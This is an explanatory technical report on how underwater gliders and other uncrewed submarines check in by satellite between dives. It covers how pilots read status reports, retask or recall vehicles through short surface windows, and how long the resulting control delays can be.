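# Scheduled Check-ins and Human Control of Underwater Vehicles

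## Why underwater vehicles report at intervals

An uncrewed underwater vehicle is a robot submarine. Oceanographers use them to measure temperature, salinity and currents, survey companies use them to map the seabed, and navies use them to hunt mines, watch other ships and, in some programmes, carry weapons. Most work without a cable. While the vehicle is submerged, its operator cannot watch its camera or correct its course at any moment, as the operator of an aerial drone usually can. It follows the instructions it was given before the dive for hours or days, and people can find out what happened and change the plan only when it is next in contact.

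### Why the link breaks at the surface

Seawater absorbs radio waves because it conducts electricity. Signals at the frequencies used by GPS and communication satellites fade within centimetres of the surface, so a vehicle even a metre down cannot get a position fix or communicate by satellite. Very low frequencies reach further, and navies use them to send short orders to crewed submarines, but they need enormous transmitters ashore, carry very little data, and give the submarine no way to reply. Sound travels well in water, but slowly. At roughly 1,500 metres a second, a message and its reply take four seconds to travel between two points three kilometres apart. The high frequencies that could carry data quickly also fade soonest, and echoes from the surface and seabed distort the signal. In practice, an acoustic modem can send brief messages over a few kilometres, and only if there is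 a receiver in range, such as one on a ship or a relay buoy.

A submerged vehicle loses GPS, which matters almost as much as losing the telephone. Spray, a vehicle from the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California, navigates underwater by dead reckoning. Rudnick, Davis and Sherman (2016) explain in *Spray Underwater Glider Operations* that it estimates its speed through the water from pressure, heading and pitch, and takes GPS fixes at the beginning and end of each dive. The difference between the estimated position and the fix shows how far the current has pushed it. Until the vehicle surfaces, nobody can measure the error in its estimated position.

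### Three classes of vehicle

A glider moves by changing its buoyancy. In Spray, a pump shifts oil between a bladder inside the pressure hull and one outside it, making the vehicle slightly lighter or heavier than the surrounding water. Its wings turn the rise or fall into forward motion along a sawtooth path. Rudnick and colleagues give a horizontal speed of about 0.25 metres a second, well below walking pace; a dive to 1,000 metres and back takes about six hours and covers 6 kilometres. Moving this slowly lets gliders operate for longer. *Autonomous Buoyancy-Driven Underwater Gliders* (Davis, Eriksen and Jones, 2002) describes early gliders that drew about one watt in all, and a Spray mission typically lasts three to five months.

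A glider can also make contact with little extra effort, since it can surface at the top of its sawtooth path. Spray typically surfaces every three to six hours. This is consistent with the fleet's totals of 193,143 dives in 28,091 days at sea, which average nearly seven dives a day, or about one every three and a half hours.

Propeller-driven autonomous underwater vehicles (AUVs) give up endurance for speed. Moline and Schofield (2009), in *Remote Real-Time Video-Enabled Docking for Underwater Autonomous Platforms*, put typical speeds above 1 metre a second, which lets an AUV hold a survey line against currents that would carry a glider away. They say duration is the main operational constraint because the vehicle must run on a single charge. Sentry, a deep-diving research AUV, made dives of 30 to 36 hours on one recent cruise, according to *Sentry Update* (2026) from UNOLS, which coordinates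 the American academic research fleet.

Underwater vehicles have no natural interval between contacts. A vehicle mapping the seabed at 5,500 metres, a depth at which Sentry worked in 2026, would have to break off its survey and surface to reach a satellite, so it may well go the whole dive without satellite contact. In a trial off California in 2006, Moline and Schofield programmed a small AUV to run a 13-kilometre survey. It surfaced within 12 metres of its goal and only then reported its position by satellite.

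The extra-large uncrewed underwater vehicle (XLUUV) is in effect a small submarine without a crew. It cruises at a few knots, and its builders aim for voyages of weeks or months, but its energy supply limits how long it can operate. The defence analyst David Strachan points out in *The Power of Persistence* (2026) that propulsion, navigation, communication and autonomy all depend on the energy aboard. Lithium-ion batteries have been the standard power source, and hydrogen fuel cells are becoming more common.

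No typical contact interval for XLUUVs is available to compare with the glider's three to six hours. Navies have good reason to keep it secret, since a timetable of surfacings would help an opponent find the vehicle. The interval still matters because it limits how far a vehicle can travel between reports. Six hours after its last report, a glider is within five or six kilometres of its reported position, ignoring currents. An XLUUV travelling at three knots could be anywhere within about 130 kilometres of its last reported position after a day out of contact.

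### From a story to a telephone call

The idea of steering underwater instruments from shore a few times a day is older than any machine that could do it. In 1989 the oceanographer Henry Stommel published *The Slocum Mission*, a science fiction story written as a memoir from about 2021. In the story, a control centre on an island off Cape Cod directs some 1,000 floats called Slocums, after the first person to sail alone around the world. The floats glide at about half a knot and surface six times a day to send data by satellite and receive steering instructions. When one float slips out of the eddy it has been studying, modellers work out which way the eddy is drifting, and the controllers steer the float back in.

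Stommel's guesses were close to how Spray operates. His half a knot is 0.26 metres a second, almost exactly Spray's speed, and his one surfacing every four hours is within Spray's usual range.

By 2001 three battery-powered gliders (Spray, Seaglider and Slocum Battery) had worked at sea, and engineers had field-tested a fourth propelled by the ocean's temperature differences, as Stommel's floats were. Communication was their weakness. According to Davis and colleagues, Spray used a satellite service with a net rate of half a byte a second, at which a two-kilobyte message takes more than an hour. Slocum Battery depended on a local radio network with a range of 30 kilometres, and Seaglider on mobile telephone coverage. Engineers were still adding Iridium, a satellite telephone network that reaches the open ocean, and Davis and colleagues expected about 40 bytes a second from it.

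Iridium made steering from shore routine. *Transition of Slocum Electric Gliders to a Sustained Operational System*, by Creed, Kerfoot and colleagues, describes how Rutgers University in New Jersey reached that point in about two years. Its first flights, after delivery in October 2002, lasted a few hours, with a research vessel standing by and the glider surfacing every 30 minutes. By the spring of 2003 the gliders flew overnight, while staff ashore waited around the clock for each call. That summer a computer began to answer the calls, an e-mail and pager system sent the team the glider's status, and the interval between surfacings rose to 60 minutes. By 2004 it was three to six hours. The team seems to have lengthened the interval more because it trusted the vehicle and the software that answered its calls than because of any change in the glider itself.

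Operators have since moved from single gliders to fleets. *Underwater glider fleet control and applications* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews fleets that observe ocean phenomena or detect targets, and the shore-based systems that control them.

### One glider's day

Redwing is a large Slocum glider that Rutgers and the manufacturer Teledyne Marine launched in October 2025 on an attempt to circle the globe. In its launch announcement, *In a World First, Autonomous Robot Glider to Circle the Globe*, Rutgers promised data by satellite every eight to twelve hours. Redwing's call logs are public, and one day of them is enough to define the terms used here.

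At 19:48 on 8 December 2025, Redwing called in from the surface of the North Atlantic, according to a log from Rutgers (2025). A planned contact like this one, in which a vehicle reports and can receive orders, is called a *check-in*. A log from the Monterey Bay Aquarium Research Institute (MBARI, 2025) includes a software routine named CheckIn that reads the Iridium link. The minutes when a check-in is possible are called the *window*.

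The glider then dived, beginning the *gap*, the time between two windows when no order can reach the vehicle. Redwing's programme had it descend to about 900 metres and climb again three times before surfacing. On the first two climbs it was to turn round 50 metres below the surface, where orders still could not reach it.

The next call came at 04:43 on 9 December, nearly nine hours after the last and 17 kilometres further on. The Rutgers (2025) log shows that the pilot, the person ashore who monitors the vehicle and sends its orders, transmitted a file of 1,307 bytes. Redwing had been steering for the same point, 38°N 50°W, for 18 days. The file replaced it with 39°N 47°W, followed by a point by Gran Canaria, the first planned stop. The glider had loaded the new course two and a half minutes after the connection opened. Changing a vehicle's route, depth, sampling or mission while it is deployed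 is called *retasking*. A further log from Rutgers (2025) shows that at 22:37 that evening Redwing was still making for the new point and had covered about 34 kilometres to the north-east.

If the pilot had thought of the change at nine the evening before, he or she would have had to wait nearly eight hours for a window to send the order, and the glider would have kept steering for the old point. That wait is part of the *control delay*, the time from an event or a human decision until the vehicle acts on the resulting order.

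A *recall* is an order to stop the mission and surface or return. *Default behaviour* is what the vehicle does when no order arrives. According to Redwing's launch announcement, if the vehicle can't connect, it "just keeps going". A vehicle may also continue by default when the connection is good. In a 2004 sample call that Creed and colleagues print, the glider's status display lists commands for the operator and counts down the seconds to the next dive. If the operator types nothing, the glider dives again without waiting for approval.

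### To know, to redirect and to stop

A check-in window can give people three separate powers, and having one doesn't guarantee having the others. Redwing's check-in of 5 December, in another log from Rutgers (2025), shows all three. The status report lists position, battery charge, leak sensors and device warnings, which lets the pilot know the state of the vehicle. One keystroke makes the glider reread its course and dive files, so the pilot can redirect it, and another ends the mission.

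Operators who hear from an underwater vehicle only at intervals learn late what it has done. Each report covers the gap that has just ended, and nothing more arrives until the next call. On one day that Rutgers (2025) recorded, the next call came nine hours later, after the vehicle had travelled 17.8 kilometres.

A damaged vehicle may still receive commands even when its operators can no longer control where it goes. On 16 January 2026, Redwing surfaced unexpectedly and could not dive again, probably after a collision with a large marine animal, according to *Redwing recovery* (2026) by the Global Ocean Observing System (GOOS), an international programme. It drifted for four months until a passing sailing research vessel picked it up on 19 May. Its satellite link still worked, and on 23 February the pilot connected and sent a command to the GPS receiver (log in Rutgers, 2026). People could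 locate Redwing and adjust its electronics, but they could not make it go anywhere.

Rudnick and colleagues describe a milder case, in which a Spray lost its tail fin, probably to fishing gear. Its pilots could no longer steer it, but it could still dive and they could still control its schedule. They had it dive less often, which made its battery last until a ship could reach it, 375 days after the mission began.

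A glider can receive an end-of-mission command only at the surface, so the command can prevent the next dive but cannot interrupt one in which something goes wrong. Creed and colleagues put a glider's speed at 20 to 24 kilometres a day, so a recall from 500 kilometres offshore takes three weeks or more. These limits are not alarming for a glider that measures salinity, but they make the command a much weaker safeguard for a vehicle that could do harm between check-ins.

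Whatever answers the call has these powers, and it need not be a person. In a trial in the Hudson River plume, Creed and colleagues' shore computer handled a glider's regular check-ins without needing a human to take part. It calculated the salinity from each status report and sent new coordinates if the glider had strayed into water saltier than 29 practical salinity units (the standard scale).

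### What a planner has to decide

Anyone designing or judging a check-in schedule must first consider the kind of contact. Surfacing gives the vehicle both a satellite link and a GPS fix, but leaves it exposed. If a relay node is within range, the vehicle can check in without surfacing. A docking station, an underwater structure where the vehicle can park, would supply power, a data connection and new orders, as Moline and Schofield note, but only where somebody has installed one.

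The Rutgers team lengthened the interval between check-ins from 30 minutes to several hours with much the same vehicle, so engineering only partly determines the interval. It also depends on how much can go wrong between check-ins and how much of that risk the operator will accept.

The planner must then decide what the pilot's orders can change. The pilot has less control than expected from the number of check-ins if orders can move a waypoint but not end the mission, or if the check-in window closes before anyone has read the report.

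Finally, the planner has to decide before launch what the vehicle will do by default if it surfaces and nobody answers, or never makes contact at all, because a vehicle that has lost contact cannot receive new instructions. Redwing's default is to keep going. This suits an unarmed instrument crossing an ocean, where one missed call does little harm and stopping in mid-Atlantic could leave it adrift for months. In an armed XLUUV, the same rule would let a broken antenna extend the mission without anyone having agreed to it.

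## One check-in at the surface, step by step

On 16 July 2026, a Slocum glider named sbu01 surfaced a few kilometres off the south coast of Long Island, New York, called a computer ashore and stayed connected for about four minutes. Rutgers (2026) hosts the log of the call, which runs from the connection to the last seconds before the dive. It shows no pilot keystrokes or file transfers. Pilots cannot attend every call because a glider surfaces several times a day for months, as *Online Navigation Planning for Long-term Autonomous Operation of Underwater Gliders* (2026) points out. An unattended call is therefore a fair example of what the glider does by itself and of when someone could have intervened.

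### What brings the glider up

The log gives the reason for surfacing as "no comms for a while", followed by the setting "start_when = 12.0". The 12 is a code for a type of trigger, not twelve hours, as the mission had been running for only 88 minutes. In Teledyne Webb Research's *Slocum Glider Operations Manual* (2010), code 12 makes the glider surface when it has had no contact for a number of seconds that the pilot sets separately. The manual's sample mission uses 1,200 seconds, or twenty minutes. The log does not show the value for sbu01 that day. Four hours was the usual interval for the gliders off Florida and Georgia in *General Anomaly Detection of Underwater Gliders Validated by Large-scale Deployment Datasets* (2023).

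This timer counts from the last contact, so it limits the time between contacts without setting a fixed timetable. If the glider calls in for some other reason, the count starts again. The gap can run a little over the limit because the timer only starts the ascent, and the glider still has to climb, fix its position and dial in.

A mission file can contain several triggers. The manual's sample mission has five, and faults have codes of their own.

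| Reason for surfacing | Code | What it tells the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| No contact for a set time | 12 | The timer ran out; this says nothing about progress |
| Waypoint reached | 8 | The glider has finished a leg of its course |
| No pitch commanded | 2 | The programmed dives and climbs are over, on schedule or early |
| No heading commanded | 3 | No waypoints remain, so the mission is over |
| Request from the science computer | 11 | The program running the instruments called for a surfacing |
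| Fault | An abort code | The glider has ended its mission and needs a decision |

The same code can mark a scheduled surfacing or a malfunction, and a pilot has to know the mission file to tell which. In the sample mission, the pitch trigger is there to catch the error when a false altimeter echo ends a dive and a climb at once. The glider then surfaces briefly and starts again. On Redwing, the glider that set out to circle the globe, the same trigger seems to be routine. Redwing surfaces after a fixed number of dives, and a Rutgers (2025) log lists "pitch not commanded" as the reason for its call of 23 December 2025.

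Faults are less ambiguous. At 00:30 on 18 August 2026, sbu01 aborted its mission because its battery voltage was too low. A log from Rutgers (2026) shows that almost fifteen hours later it was at a command prompt reading "A 9", where A means abort and 9 means low voltage.

### The climb, the antenna and the first fix

At the end of one dive in Redwing's December log, the surfacing routine apparently took over about eight and a half minutes before the call connected. The GPS receiver gave its first readings nearly six minutes after the routine took over. At Redwing's average climbing speed of 0.16 metres a second, the glider would have risen about 55 metres in that time. This fits its programme, in which it turns round 50 metres below the surface on its earlier climbs.

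At the surface, the glider has to lift its antenna clear of the water. A Slocum carries its antennas in the tail fin, so it slides a battery pack fully forward to push the nose down and pumps air from inside the hull into a 1.4-litre bladder in the tail. It then floats with its tail in the air.

GPS and Iridium share one antenna on the Slocum described in the manual, which helps explain why the glider gets a fix before it calls. On 16 July, sbu01 had a valid position within a minute of its last invalid reading, and it began its successful call attempt about five seconds after the last update. Redwing's receiver at first repeated the position from before the dive, 12.5 kilometres away, but the software marked it as invalid, which kept the glider from reporting an outdated position.

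The glider also uses the fix to estimate the current it met during the dive, and can correct its next course to account for it. At 16:33 sbu01 estimated the current at about 3 centimetres a second, which required no correction. Another log from Rutgers (2026) records a call at 20:58 the same day, when the estimate had risen to 13 centimetres a second, around half a typical glider's speed and enough to require a substantial correction.

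### Getting through

A vehicle can reach shore through Iridium in two main ways. The Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution (WHOI), which builds communication equipment for underwater vehicles, describes both in *Iridium Interface Board*. A data call keeps a line open between the vehicle's modem and a computer on the internet, while Short-Burst Data works more like a text message. Slocum gliders normally use a call, and the open line lets a pilot type a command and see the response.

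According to the log, sbu01 connected on its third attempt, about fifteen seconds after dialling. The best-known figure for comparison is now old. Yahnker, Bozzone and colleagues (2012) reported in *Enhancements and performance of Seaglider Iridium communications system* that the Seaglider, another make of glider, connected on the first call almost 90% of the time after improvements to its hardware and software. They worked for iRobot, which was then selling the vehicle.

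Newer figures come from two counters in Slocum gliders' reports, apparently one for numbers dialled and one for calls connected. Between the 16 July call and one on 24 July, logged by Rutgers (2026), sbu01 dialled 98 times and connected 80 times (82%). Between July 2022 and March 2025, ru26d connected on 86% of 2,325 dials, according to logs from Rutgers (2022) and Rutgers (2025). Over nine hours, ru34 connected on all seven of its dials, according to two logs, Rutgers (2026) and Rutgers (2026). These rates include repeat dials after a failure, so they are not directly comparable with the 2012 figure for first calls. They show no sign that connecting has become much more reliable since then.

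Over its whole life, sbu01's counters recorded 4,310 calls from 15,682 dials, or only 27%. The log contains no explanation for the low rate. A glider left switched on in a workshop, with no view of the sky, would run up failed dials quickly, but this is a guess.

Failures cluster, so a success rate alone is a poor forecast of how often several dials in a row will fail. If each dial failed 18% of the time, independently of the others, five in a row would fail about once in 5,000 surfacings, but clustering makes such runs more likely. *Observation of wave propagation over 1,000 km into Antarctica winter pack ice* (2023) describes drifting buoys that sent their data by Iridium messages. About 95% of the data arrived, and most of the losses came from outages of up to five days, after which a buoy restarted and lost what it had stored. The longest silence matters more for control than the average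 success rate, and the average was a poor guide to it.

Even a call that connects may be of no use to a pilot. On 24 July, sbu01's line opened more than four minutes after its GPS fix, perhaps because an earlier call had dropped. By then the glider was closing its files for the dive. It switched off its Iridium console less than two minutes later, and the pilot's menu never appeared.

### The report, the menu and the countdown

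After connecting on 16 July, sbu01 printed its status report six times, about 48 seconds apart. The report gives the vehicle's position and its battery and leak sensor readings. It also gives the vacuum inside the hull, which would weaken if air or water got in, and the number of device errors, which was zero.

A shore computer can use these reports to make forecasts, such as when the battery will run out. A March status page for sbu01 (WHOI, 2026) forecasts 15 June from the reports alone, but 29 May from the data files, which include more recent and heavier use. A pilot who received only the status reports might have overestimated the battery's remaining life by 17 days.

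Each report after the first came with the menu. The pilot could end the mission or resume it, which made the glider dive at once. Another key kept the glider at the surface for five more minutes. Others made it send files, reread its instructions or print its device warnings. The pilot could also have it hang up and call back some minutes later. SWFSC's *Slocum Glider Pilot Reference*, a guide from a US government fisheries laboratory, lists another command, which fetches new files from a folder ashore. A pilot can use it to load a revised course during the call if the file is already in that folder.

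The countdown below the menu stood at 197 seconds when it first appeared and at 3 seconds in the last report, at 16:37:07. That was all the time anyone had to read the report, decide that something was wrong and press a key. The mission file sets this wait separately for each trigger. In the manual's sample mission, the wait is five minutes for a timed surfacing but only 15 seconds when the dives have ended early, although that may be when a pilot would want to look more closely.

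Some calls involve more traffic, but not necessarily a person. On 25 June, sbu01 surfaced because it had reached a waypoint, according to a log from Rutgers (2026). Soon after it connected, commands from shore made it look for new files covering its dives, waypoints, sampling and surfacings. It found none and then received a command to send its data. The speed and regularity of the exchange suggest that a script sent the commands.

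By contrast, ru26d received individual commands at a prompt off the Antarctic Peninsula in March 2025, because its mission had ended. It drew in oil to reduce its buoyancy, switched off its air pump, sent four files, and hung up with an order to call back in one minute.

### How long the files take

Vehicles send only a reduced version of their data by satellite and keep the full record on board until they are recovered. Even so, sending files can take up most of a surfacing. In December 2025, Redwing sent 36,362 bytes of flight data in 279 seconds, or about 130 bytes a second. In March 2025, ru26d sent 106 bytes a second. Both rates are higher than the 40 bytes a second that Davis and colleagues expected from Iridium in 2002, but well below the nominal 2.4 kilobits (300 bytes) a second that *Integrating Small Satellite Communication in an Autonomous Vehicle Network* (2017) gives for small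 Iridium transceivers. The Slocum software allows for 100 bytes a second and limits one batch to 180 kilobytes in half an hour.

On 25 June sbu01 set out to send five files totaling 102 kilobytes, which takes 13 to 17 minutes at the rates above. Orders are much smaller, and the 1,307-byte file that changed Redwing's course in December would need 10 to 13 seconds. A planner who wants a short window can have the vehicle send less data, since cutting the orders would save almost nothing.

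File transfers can also fail. A log from Rutgers (2026) records an error on 20 July in sending sbu01's files. The glider then opened a new log file and continued its routine.

### The last fix and the dive

When the countdown runs out, the glider takes a second position fix. *Anomaly Detection of Underwater Gliders Verified by Deployment Data* (2022) explains that wind pushes a floating glider along, and that a fix at each end of the surfacing lets the software separate this drift from the current that acted on the glider under water. The second fix is also the starting point for dead reckoning on the next dive.

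The log of 16 July stops while the glider is still closing its files, but the one from 24 July continues slightly longer. In it, the glider times out waiting for a keystroke, begins waiting for its final GPS fix, and disables the Iridium console. After that, a pilot cannot reach it, even though it is still afloat. To dive, a Slocum lets the air in its tail bladder back into the hull and makes itself heavier than the water.

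On 16 July, sbu01 spent about six minutes at the surface, counting from its first GPS readings to the end of the countdown. Redwing's December log ends nearly 13 minutes after its first GPS readings. By then Redwing had sent four files and was still at the surface.

### What a call costs in energy

The battery counter on sbu01 rose by 0.025 ampere-hours during the four-minute July call. At 16.3 volts, that is about 1.5 kilojoules for the whole vehicle, an average of about 6 watts. Redwing's figures for its longer call also come to about 6 watts. The manual lists the Iridium radio at 1.1 watts, so most of the power probably goes to the computers, sensors and other equipment running at the same time. Sending the 102 kilobytes of 25 June would have taken roughly 5 to 6 kilojoules.

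These amounts are small; the July call used about 0.0035% of the battery. Over the following eight days sbu01 drew an average of 4 watts, so it would have used around 1 kilojoule in those four minutes even if it had stayed submerged. That average is high for a glider, probably because sbu01 was working in shallow water and had to run its pump often. For a deep glider drawing 1 watt, the extra energy used at the surface would be larger relative to what it uses submerged. The figure for the July call leaves out the energy for raising the tail and for any pumping needed to reach the surface.

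Based on these numbers, saving energy is a weak reason on its own to keep a Slocum's calls short. In the 2022 paper on anomaly detection, the glider limits its data to spend less time at the surface, where ships and other dangers threaten it. A vehicle trying to stay hidden also risks having its transmission intercepted.

### How a Seaglider makes the same call

The University of Washington developed the Seaglider, and its Applied Physics Laboratory (APL-UW) describes the vehicle's settings in the *Parameter Reference Manual* (2021). The Seaglider normally calls after every dive, though a pilot can have it complete several dives between calls. It takes a GPS fix, dials, exchanges files and takes a second fix before diving again. The example settings allow it 15 minutes to find its position and five attempts to call, with 60 seconds between attempts so that the satellites can move into better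 positions. Other settings determine what it does if every attempt fails.

The Slocum and the Seaglider differ mainly in how they receive orders. A Slocum opens a connection and waits for someone to type commands, while a Seaglider downloads a command file that the pilot has left on a shore computer. The Seaglider always downloads this file before sending any of its own data, so if the connection drops halfway through, it has probably received its orders already and the interruption cuts off scientific data instead.

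The directive on the last line of the file determines what the Seaglider does next. One directive lets it carry on as it is, another holds it at the surface, where it keeps calling, and a third sends it back to diving. With the example settings, a Seaglider held at the surface sleeps for eight minutes between calls, and each call takes about two minutes, so the pilot can reach it about every ten minutes.

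The drawback of fetching orders first is that the pilot wrote them before seeing the report the vehicle is about to send. Suppose the report shows that the glider is heading into a shipping lane. A Slocum pilot who is watching can act before the countdown ends, or press the key to get five more minutes. A Seaglider pilot may have to wait for the next call, after another complete dive, unless the vehicle already has orders to stay at the surface.

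The Seaglider's method is safer for a vehicle that nobody is watching, because the pilot can write an order at any time between calls and does not have to be awake when the vehicle calls. In practice the two methods overlap. The script that apparently handled sbu01's call on 25 June used the Slocum's open line to check for waiting files, much as a Seaglider does.

### What newer satellite services change

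Iridium introduced a small module called the Certus 9704 in December 2024, with a new messaging service and better file transfer, according to an announcement carried by Energy Daily. On its *Autonomous Operations* page, Iridium also promotes its equipment as a way to shorten surface windows, citing quick connection to the network and compact antennas. It gives no measurements there, so it is unclear how much shorter the window would be for a glider in waves.

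Faster satellite services have been available for years for vehicles with enough power and room. The 2017 paper on small satellites lists Iridium's fastest service at 134 kilobits a second, with a power draw of up to 31 watts. An older report in Marine Technology News describes a rival service at 464 kilobits a second on the Wave Glider, which stays at the surface and can carry a domed antenna. Sending sbu01's 102 kilobytes at 134 kilobits a second would take about six seconds instead of a quarter of an hour, and would use much less energy despite the higher power draw.

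The gliders in these logs had not made that change. In July 2026 sbu01 was still dialling a shore modem, which answered at a nominal 4,800 bits a second. A faster link would not have shortened its 16 July call much, because the glider sent no files and spent most of the call waiting for a keystroke.

Messages could remove that wait, because the vehicle would not need to keep a connection open. Short orders can already be sent this way, because a Seaglider can be set to check for signed text messages and treat them as command files. But the short-burst messages in the 2017 paper carry less than 340 bytes, so Redwing's new course would have needed at least four of them. The glider would also have to stay at the surface and listen after sending its report, however fast its modem, so that the pilot could reply in the same window.

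## Changing or recalling a mission through a window

An order must be ready before the window closes, whether a pilot types it during the call or leaves it ashore for the vehicle to collect. The Seaglider is the best example of what this requires, because its developers have published what each order does. Its pilots steer it by editing files on a base station, the shore computer that answers the glider's calls.

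### What an order can change

Pilots of the newest Seaglider work mainly with four files, according to its user guide, the University of Washington Applied Physics Laboratory's *SGX documentation* (2024). The command file sets values such as the target depth and length of a dive. The targets file lists each waypoint, how close the glider must get for it to count as reached, and which waypoint to head for next. The science file sets how often the sensors take readings at different depths. A batch file, which pilots create only when they need one, holds one-off commands, such as one to resend lost data.

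Some settings have to change together. A Seaglider calculates its vertical speed from the target depth and the dive time, so a dive to 990 metres in 330 minutes gives 10 centimetres a second. A pilot who cut the depth to 800 metres without changing the dive time would slow the glider to about 8 centimetres a second.

The pilot can also change the time of the next contact by shortening the dives or having the glider complete several between calls. This setting needs particular care because a mistake can delay the next call, when the pilot could correct it. If a pilot raised the number of five-hour dives between calls from one to four, they could not reverse the change for about twenty hours.

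### Delivery and confirmation

Pilots edit the files with small programs that validate and log each change, according to slides from the University of Washington Applied Physics Laboratory (2024). The glider collects any waiting files when it next calls. The base station then renames each file with the dive and call numbers, which gives the pilot a history of every order sent.

That history shows that an order went out. To check that the glider used it, the pilot needs the log of the next dive, which arrives at the next check-in and lists the value of each setting during that dive. Batch commands are quicker to confirm, because the glider runs them during the call and writes any output to a file. The *Mid-survey Piloting Guide* (updated June 2025) tells pilots of Seagliders that record underwater sound to read this file to confirm that the recorder has switched to a new memory card. On the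 newer gliders, the command that should print the card number prints nothing, so pilots have to keep track of the number themselves.

A shorter order is more likely to get through a poor connection. A pilot can put a one-off command in the command file, which the glider always fetches first, instead of sending a separate batch file.

### $GO, $RESUME and $QUIT

APL-UW defines three directives for routine use on the last line of the command file. Their effect depends on what the glider is already doing.

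| Directive | Glider making its normal dives | Glider holding at the surface |
|---|---|---|
| $GO | Continues diving | Stays at the surface |
| $RESUME | Continues diving | Starts diving again |
| $QUIT | Holds at the surface | Stays at the surface |

$QUIT takes effect the next time the glider surfaces and calls successfully. The glider then stays at the surface and calls at an interval the pilot has set.

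$GO and $RESUME do the same thing on a glider that is working normally, so it is easy to leave the wrong one in place. If the glider goes below its maximum permitted depth, it aborts the dive and holds at the surface so that someone can investigate. It stays there if the file ends in $GO, but if a pilot has left $RESUME there, the glider collects it at the next call and dives again before anyone has examined the fault. Pilots therefore replace $RESUME with $GO once the glider is diving regularly. They need $RESUME again if the glider stops because it has reached its limit on dives, and they have to remember to change back to $GO afterwards.

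At launch, pilots use the directives to release the glider one dive at a time. The file starts with $QUIT, which keeps the glider at the surface while the team in the boat checks how it floats. The pilot then changes this to $RESUME, and the glider collects the file and dives. While the glider is under water, the pilot puts $QUIT back so it will stop after the first dive. The pilot examines that dive before approving a second.

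### Recalling a glider

A planned recall takes several orders. The pilot first changes the targets file to send the glider to a recovery point. There it makes short, shallow dives while the boat is on its way, so it stays near the surface and calls often. When the boat is close, the pilot sends $QUIT and adjusts the interval between calls. The base station can forward each new position to the crew by text message.

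Before authorising anyone to lift the glider out of the water, the pilot checks the pressure inside the hull, because a rise could mean the batteries are giving off gas.

In an emergency the pilot can skip the journey and send $QUIT immediately. The glider then stays at the surface and drifts until someone retrieves it.

### Why the delay can exceed one gap

Suppose a glider makes five-hour dives, with ten-minute windows at the surface between them, and a sensor fails one hour into a dive. The pilot learns of the failure four hours later, when the glider surfaces, and needs forty minutes to decide what to do. The glider dives again after ten minutes, so the order can't reach it until the next surfacing. That is 9 hours and 10 minutes after the failure, even though the glider was never out of contact for more than five hours.

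If a dive lasts *D*, a window lasts *W*, and the event comes a time *x* into the dive, an order that misses the first window but is ready for the next arrives after

(*D* − *x*) + *W* + *D*.

With these figures, the delay ranges from 5 hours 10 minutes for an event just before surfacing to 10 hours 10 minutes for an event at the start of the dive.

Deciding slightly faster may not get an order to the vehicle any sooner. Any decision that takes between ten minutes and about five hours goes out at the next surfacing, so a pilot who cuts the time from forty minutes to twenty gains nothing. Deciding in under ten minutes gets the order there about five hours earlier, provided the vehicle can still accept orders after it has reported, as a Slocum can. With a Seaglider, even an instant decision will normally wait for the next call.

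| What happens after the glider reports | Time from event to order |
|---|---|
| Pilot sends an order within the same window | 4 h to 4 h 10 min |
| Glider holds at the surface and calls every ten minutes | 4 h 40 min to 4 h 50 min |
| Glider dives while the pilot decides | 9 h 10 min |
| Glider dives, and the next transfer fails | 14 h 20 min |

A pilot can reach the top row by preparing orders for foreseeable problems. If a revised course for a strong current is already written and checked, the pilot only has to recognise the current in the report and send the file. The newer Seaglider software also lets a pilot load a condition with a command to run if the condition is true. The pilot then decides before the event, and must have anticipated it correctly.

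Holding the vehicle at the surface gives a pilot time to deal with problems that nobody foresaw. A Slocum pilot who is watching the call can keep pressing the key that adds five minutes. A Seaglider pilot has to leave $QUIT in the file before the glider surfaces, and so must suspect in advance that the report will need attention. The vehicle also drifts for the extra forty minutes or so at the surface, where it is easiest to hit or find.

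A nine-hour delay would matter more for an XLUUV, which at three knots would cover about 50 kilometres in that time.

### Planning two dives ahead

The *Mid-survey Piloting Guide* describes a case in which a late order could cause a glider to hit the seabed. The glider is diving to about 1,000 metres and heading for shallower water, where the bottom rises quickly to 900 metres. It has no working altimeter, because the pings would spoil its sound recordings, so the pilot must set a safe depth. Pilots look 24 to 48 hours ahead and keep the deepest point of each dive about 100 metres above the charted bottom, since the charts may be wrong.

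The pilot's log projects each surfacing and its distance from the 1,000-metre contour:

| End of dive | Expected time (UTC) | Distance to the contour |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12:00 | 12 km |
| 13 | 17:00 | 8 km |
| 14 | 22:00 | 4 km |
| 15 | 03:00 | At the contour |

Dive 12 ended at 12:05, at 11.5 kilometres, so the forecast was good. The pilot concludes that an order for 800 metres, with a dive time of 290 minutes, must be on the base station before 22:00.

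The glider will collect that order at the end of dive 14 and use it on dive 15. But it collects the order before it reports on dive 14, so the pilot's latest report is from dive 13. This is why the guide says pilots must plan command files two dives ahead. The pilot must forecast where the glider will be some ten hours after its last known position.

The glider should reach the contour at the end of dive 15, so the 800-metre limit takes effect on that dive, one dive before the glider is due to cross. The early change makes dive 15 shallower, but it protects the glider if a current carries it forward faster than expected, and it leaves a second chance at 03:00 if the 22:00 transfer fails. The guide tells pilots to accept the shallower dive and to open the copy on the base station to check that the new file is there.

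### Who reads the report

These calculations all assume that someone reads the report when it arrives, but often nobody does. At night or outside working hours, a glider without a pilot on duty follows its most recent instructions, according to the Oxford Robotics Institute's *Autonomous piloting of gliders for ocean monitoring*. The University of Washington Applied Physics Laboratory says one check a day may be enough on routine Seaglider deployments. That is reasonable for a healthy glider in open water, but it can cause long delays. With five-hour dives, an event at the start of a dive could wait five hours to be reported, up to a day to be read and another five hours for the next window, or about 34 hours in all. Most of that delay comes from the pilot's timetable, so surfacing more often would do little to reduce it.

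Alerts are the usual way to shorten the wait for a pilot, though they can't make the glider surface sooner. Slides from a second webinar by the University of Washington Applied Physics Laboratory (2024) show how pilots subscribe to different kinds of message, including one for critical problems, and turn them on and off according to the duty roster. Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Diving for Data* describes three pilots whose phones wake them when a glider needs help.

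Several years ago, the same team of pilots looked after 64 gliders, with up to 26 in the water at once, according to Oceanus, the institution's magazine. If each called every six hours, those 26 would make about 100 calls a day, far too many for a few people to read closely.

### Wrong orders and old ones

Software can check that a waypoint is a valid position, but not that it is the one the pilot intended. A log in the piloting guide shows how easily such errors arise. It gives each surfacing in three time zones, and converts 03:00 UTC to 22:00 Pacific Daylight Time instead of 20:00. A pilot who planned by that column would arrive two hours late for the window.

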